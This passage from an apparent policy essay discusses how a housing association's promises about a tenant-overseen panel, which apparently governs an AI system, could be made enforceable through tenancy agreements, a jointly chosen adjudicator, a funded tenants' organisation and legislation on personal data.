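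### Making the promises enforceable

The association could write its promises into the tenancy agreement. A tenant could then take a breach to court, if local law allows it and the association can't change the agreement just by sending a letter. The agreement should name an adjudicator, chosen jointly by the panel and the association, to decide any claim that a ruling is illegal or technically impossible, so that the association can't use such claims as a veto.

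Few tenants would sue over one leaked remark, and a court might award them very little. It would be more effective for the agreement to bar the association from evicting tenants or pursuing debts with information it got by breaking the panel's rules, because its arrears team would then gain nothing from a leak. A tenants' organisation with its own funds and a right to sue could enforce the agreement for all tenants, much as a separate non-profit holds MathOverflow's right to leave Stack Exchange.

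A tenancy agreement normally gives no rights to a neighbour who owns his flat, because he never signed one. His right to see and answer an accusation would probably have to come from legislation, such as a law on personal data. Legislation could also bind landlords who would never volunteer to share control. It would be much too slow for choosing a model or a default tone, but it could require a panel, set the panel's minimum budget and forbid the landlord to abolish it.
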